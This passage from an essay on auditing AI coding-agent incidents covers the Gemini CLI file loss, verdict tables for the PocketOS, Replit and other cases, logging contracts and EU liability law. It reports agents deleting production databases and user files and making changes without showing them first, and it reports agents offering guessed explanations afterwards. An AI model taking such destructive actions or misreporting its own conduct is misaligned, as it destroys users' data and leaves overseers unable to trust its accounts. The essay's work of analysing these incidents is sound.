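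Agents often produce such explanations after an incident, and some people treat them as confessions. Crane describes Cursor's answer as the agent "on the record, in writing". After another incident, one programmer argued in a Hacker News thread copied by frontpage that a model asked for its reasons merely acts out how a person might answer. Another replied that a model can at least reread the whole conversation, and faster than a person can.

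An investigator can use the logs to check an agent's statement that it received a certain rule or sent a certain command, but not its claim that it "panicked". The agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but the verdict should rest on the recorded calls.

### Lost files and an undetermined verdict

The Hacker News thread was about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move his files into a new folder, and the files disappeared. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database gives the date as 21 July 2025.

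WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the usual explanation. The agent ran `mkdir` to create a folder and did not notice that the command failed. It then tried to move the files into the missing folder. When the destination does not exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the destination's name. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

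Microsoft's documentation casts doubt on whether the files were overwritten. Microsoft states that `move` asks before replacing a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands). The incident database describes the transcript as a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell `move` runs a different command. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, moving several files to a missing folder with that command renames the first file and then produces an error that the file already exists. In that case, most of Gupta's files should have stayed where they were.

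One commenter in the thread also pointed out that the overwriting should have left a file with the folder's name, but the listing in the transcript shows none. Another suggested that the agent had created the folder one level up and later searched in the wrong place, although WinBuzzer reports that Gupta could not find the folder either. A third quoted Gupta's note that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command and had written the analysis with AI's help. These comments are unverified, but together with Microsoft's documentation they make the usual explanation too weak to support a verdict.

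The party at fault depends on what happened to `mkdir`:

| Result of `mkdir` | Party at fault for the false belief that the folder existed |
|---|---|
| Reported success but created no folder | Tool |
| Reported an error, which the harness lost | Agent |
| Reported an error, which the model ignored | Agent |
| Created the folder somewhere else, as requested | Agent |

The agent said the command "likely failed silently", which would put the fault on the tool, but "likely" shows that this was a guess. The correct verdict is "undetermined". Three records would probably have settled the question: the status code `mkdir` returned, the program that interpreted the commands, and a list of the files before and after each step.

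Gupta criticises the agent for not checking that the folder existed after trying to create it. Adding such a check is sensible advice for whoever builds the harness, but blaming the agent for omitting it applies a hindsight contract unless somebody had already given the agent that rule. Microsoft's documentation does not require the destination of a `move` to exist, since the command also renames files, so the agent would not have broken the command's precondition even if WinBuzzer's explanation were entirely correct.

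The four incidents show how much a later rule can change a verdict:

| Incident | Verdict under rules in force | Verdict under a later rule |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent, for guessing | Also Railway, for deleting at once |
| Grigorev's course platform | Agent, for deleting more than the duplicates | Shared with Grigorev, for not reviewing the command |
| Replit | Agent, for making a change without showing it first | Also Replit, for giving the agent write access to production data |
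| Gemini CLI | Undetermined | Agent, for not checking the folder |

Replit's later rule comes from separating its development and production databases, a change that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes. Replit now connects agent sessions to the development database and, for most apps, lets the agent read production data only through a read-only copy. Railway and Replit both responded by limiting the damage an agent can do, which is more reliable than giving the model another instruction.

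### Who writes the contract and keeps the log?

The parties to an incident have an interest in its verdict. A vendor can write a precondition so strict that few requests meet it, and its tool will then rarely be blamed. An agent's developer can demand results that the vendor never offered. It is safest for both to accept one version of the contract before the first call and to store its hash with every record. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does, so neither side can substitute a later version unnoticed.

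The evidence is often divided too. After the PocketOS deletion, the customer had the agent's conversation, while Railway had the server's records and the token's permissions. Neither side's account was neutral. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his, and Abdelwahab was writing for Railway, whose interface had carried out the deletion. But both posts print the same request, so an auditor can rely on it more than on anything only one of them reports. In the Replit case, a single company supplied both the agent and the database, so its customer had little evidence besides screenshots.

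Two companies can each keep a log and compare them. If the agent's log shows a request for 50 euros and the tool's log shows 100, the companies know that something is wrong but not which log is false. Signed requests and replies would let them tell. A company could still omit an embarrassing call, but numbering the calls makes the gap visible.

A third party, such as a gateway operator, can hold another copy. This helps most if neither side alone can choose or dismiss that third party. The ledger's totals still have to come from whoever runs it.

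### Should an audit name anyone?

Many software companies avoid naming culprits after an incident. In a blameless review, the people involved describe what they did, what they saw and what they expected, without fear of punishment. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would explain the failure, so it is likely to happen again. Critics of blame add that investigators tend to stop once they have found somebody to accuse, and that decisions look more foolish afterwards than they did at the time.

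A contract verdict avoids part of this objection because it names a component rather than an engineer, as in "The refund tool broke version 3 of its contract." Investigators can also start the upstream search from that component. Grigorev's account shows that naming a party need not end the inquiry. He blamed himself, but most of his changes were to the system: deletion protection, backups outside Terraform's control, a shared state file and a nightly test that restores the database from its backup.

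But everyone in a company may know which team maintains the refund tool. If managers count verdicts when they decide on promotions, the team has a reason to weaken the tool's postconditions or switch off its monitor. A company that wants teams to be honest in their contracts should keep these counts out of performance reviews and treat a newly discovered gap in a contract as a useful finding.

The blameless approach is harder to apply between companies. Colleagues can agree that nobody will be punished, but a customer and a vendor may still have to decide who pays for the loss, so they need a statement of which side failed to do what it promised. They can still interview their engineers without blaming them and handle payment separately.

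### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that writes code or issues refunds would normally fall outside this category, so its operator decides whether to keep an adequate record.

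Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty applies once there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident, so a provider cannot wait until the cause is confirmed. Until it has informed the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

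The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for most of these rules, including the logging rules, to December 2027. An investigator in late 2026 cannot assume that a company was required to keep these logs. Separately, since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

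The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without negligence. Individuals can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of data they do not use professionally. PocketOS's business records and the shop's overpaid refunds would not qualify. Who pays for losses like these depends on the companies' commercial terms and national law.

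Under the directive, a claimant generally has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whereas a monitor checks whether a tool kept its contract. Suppose a photo storage service's contract states that one request deletes all of a customer's pictures and backups at once. A monitor would report no violation when the service did this, but a court might decide that customers were entitled to expect a warning or a chance to undo the deletion. A tool can also break its contract without harming anyone, in which case there is nothing to compensate.

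The verdict can still be valuable evidence because it shows what the agent requested, what the tool did and which written condition failed. A court can consider who wrote that condition, whether the other side accepted it and whether the log is complete. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer that kept good records may therefore be in a better position than one that kept none.

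A court also has to identify a person or company that can be liable, and the blame label "agent" does not identify one. In the PocketOS case, that label covers a model from Anthropic, a harness from Cursor, and instructions and a stored token from PocketOS.
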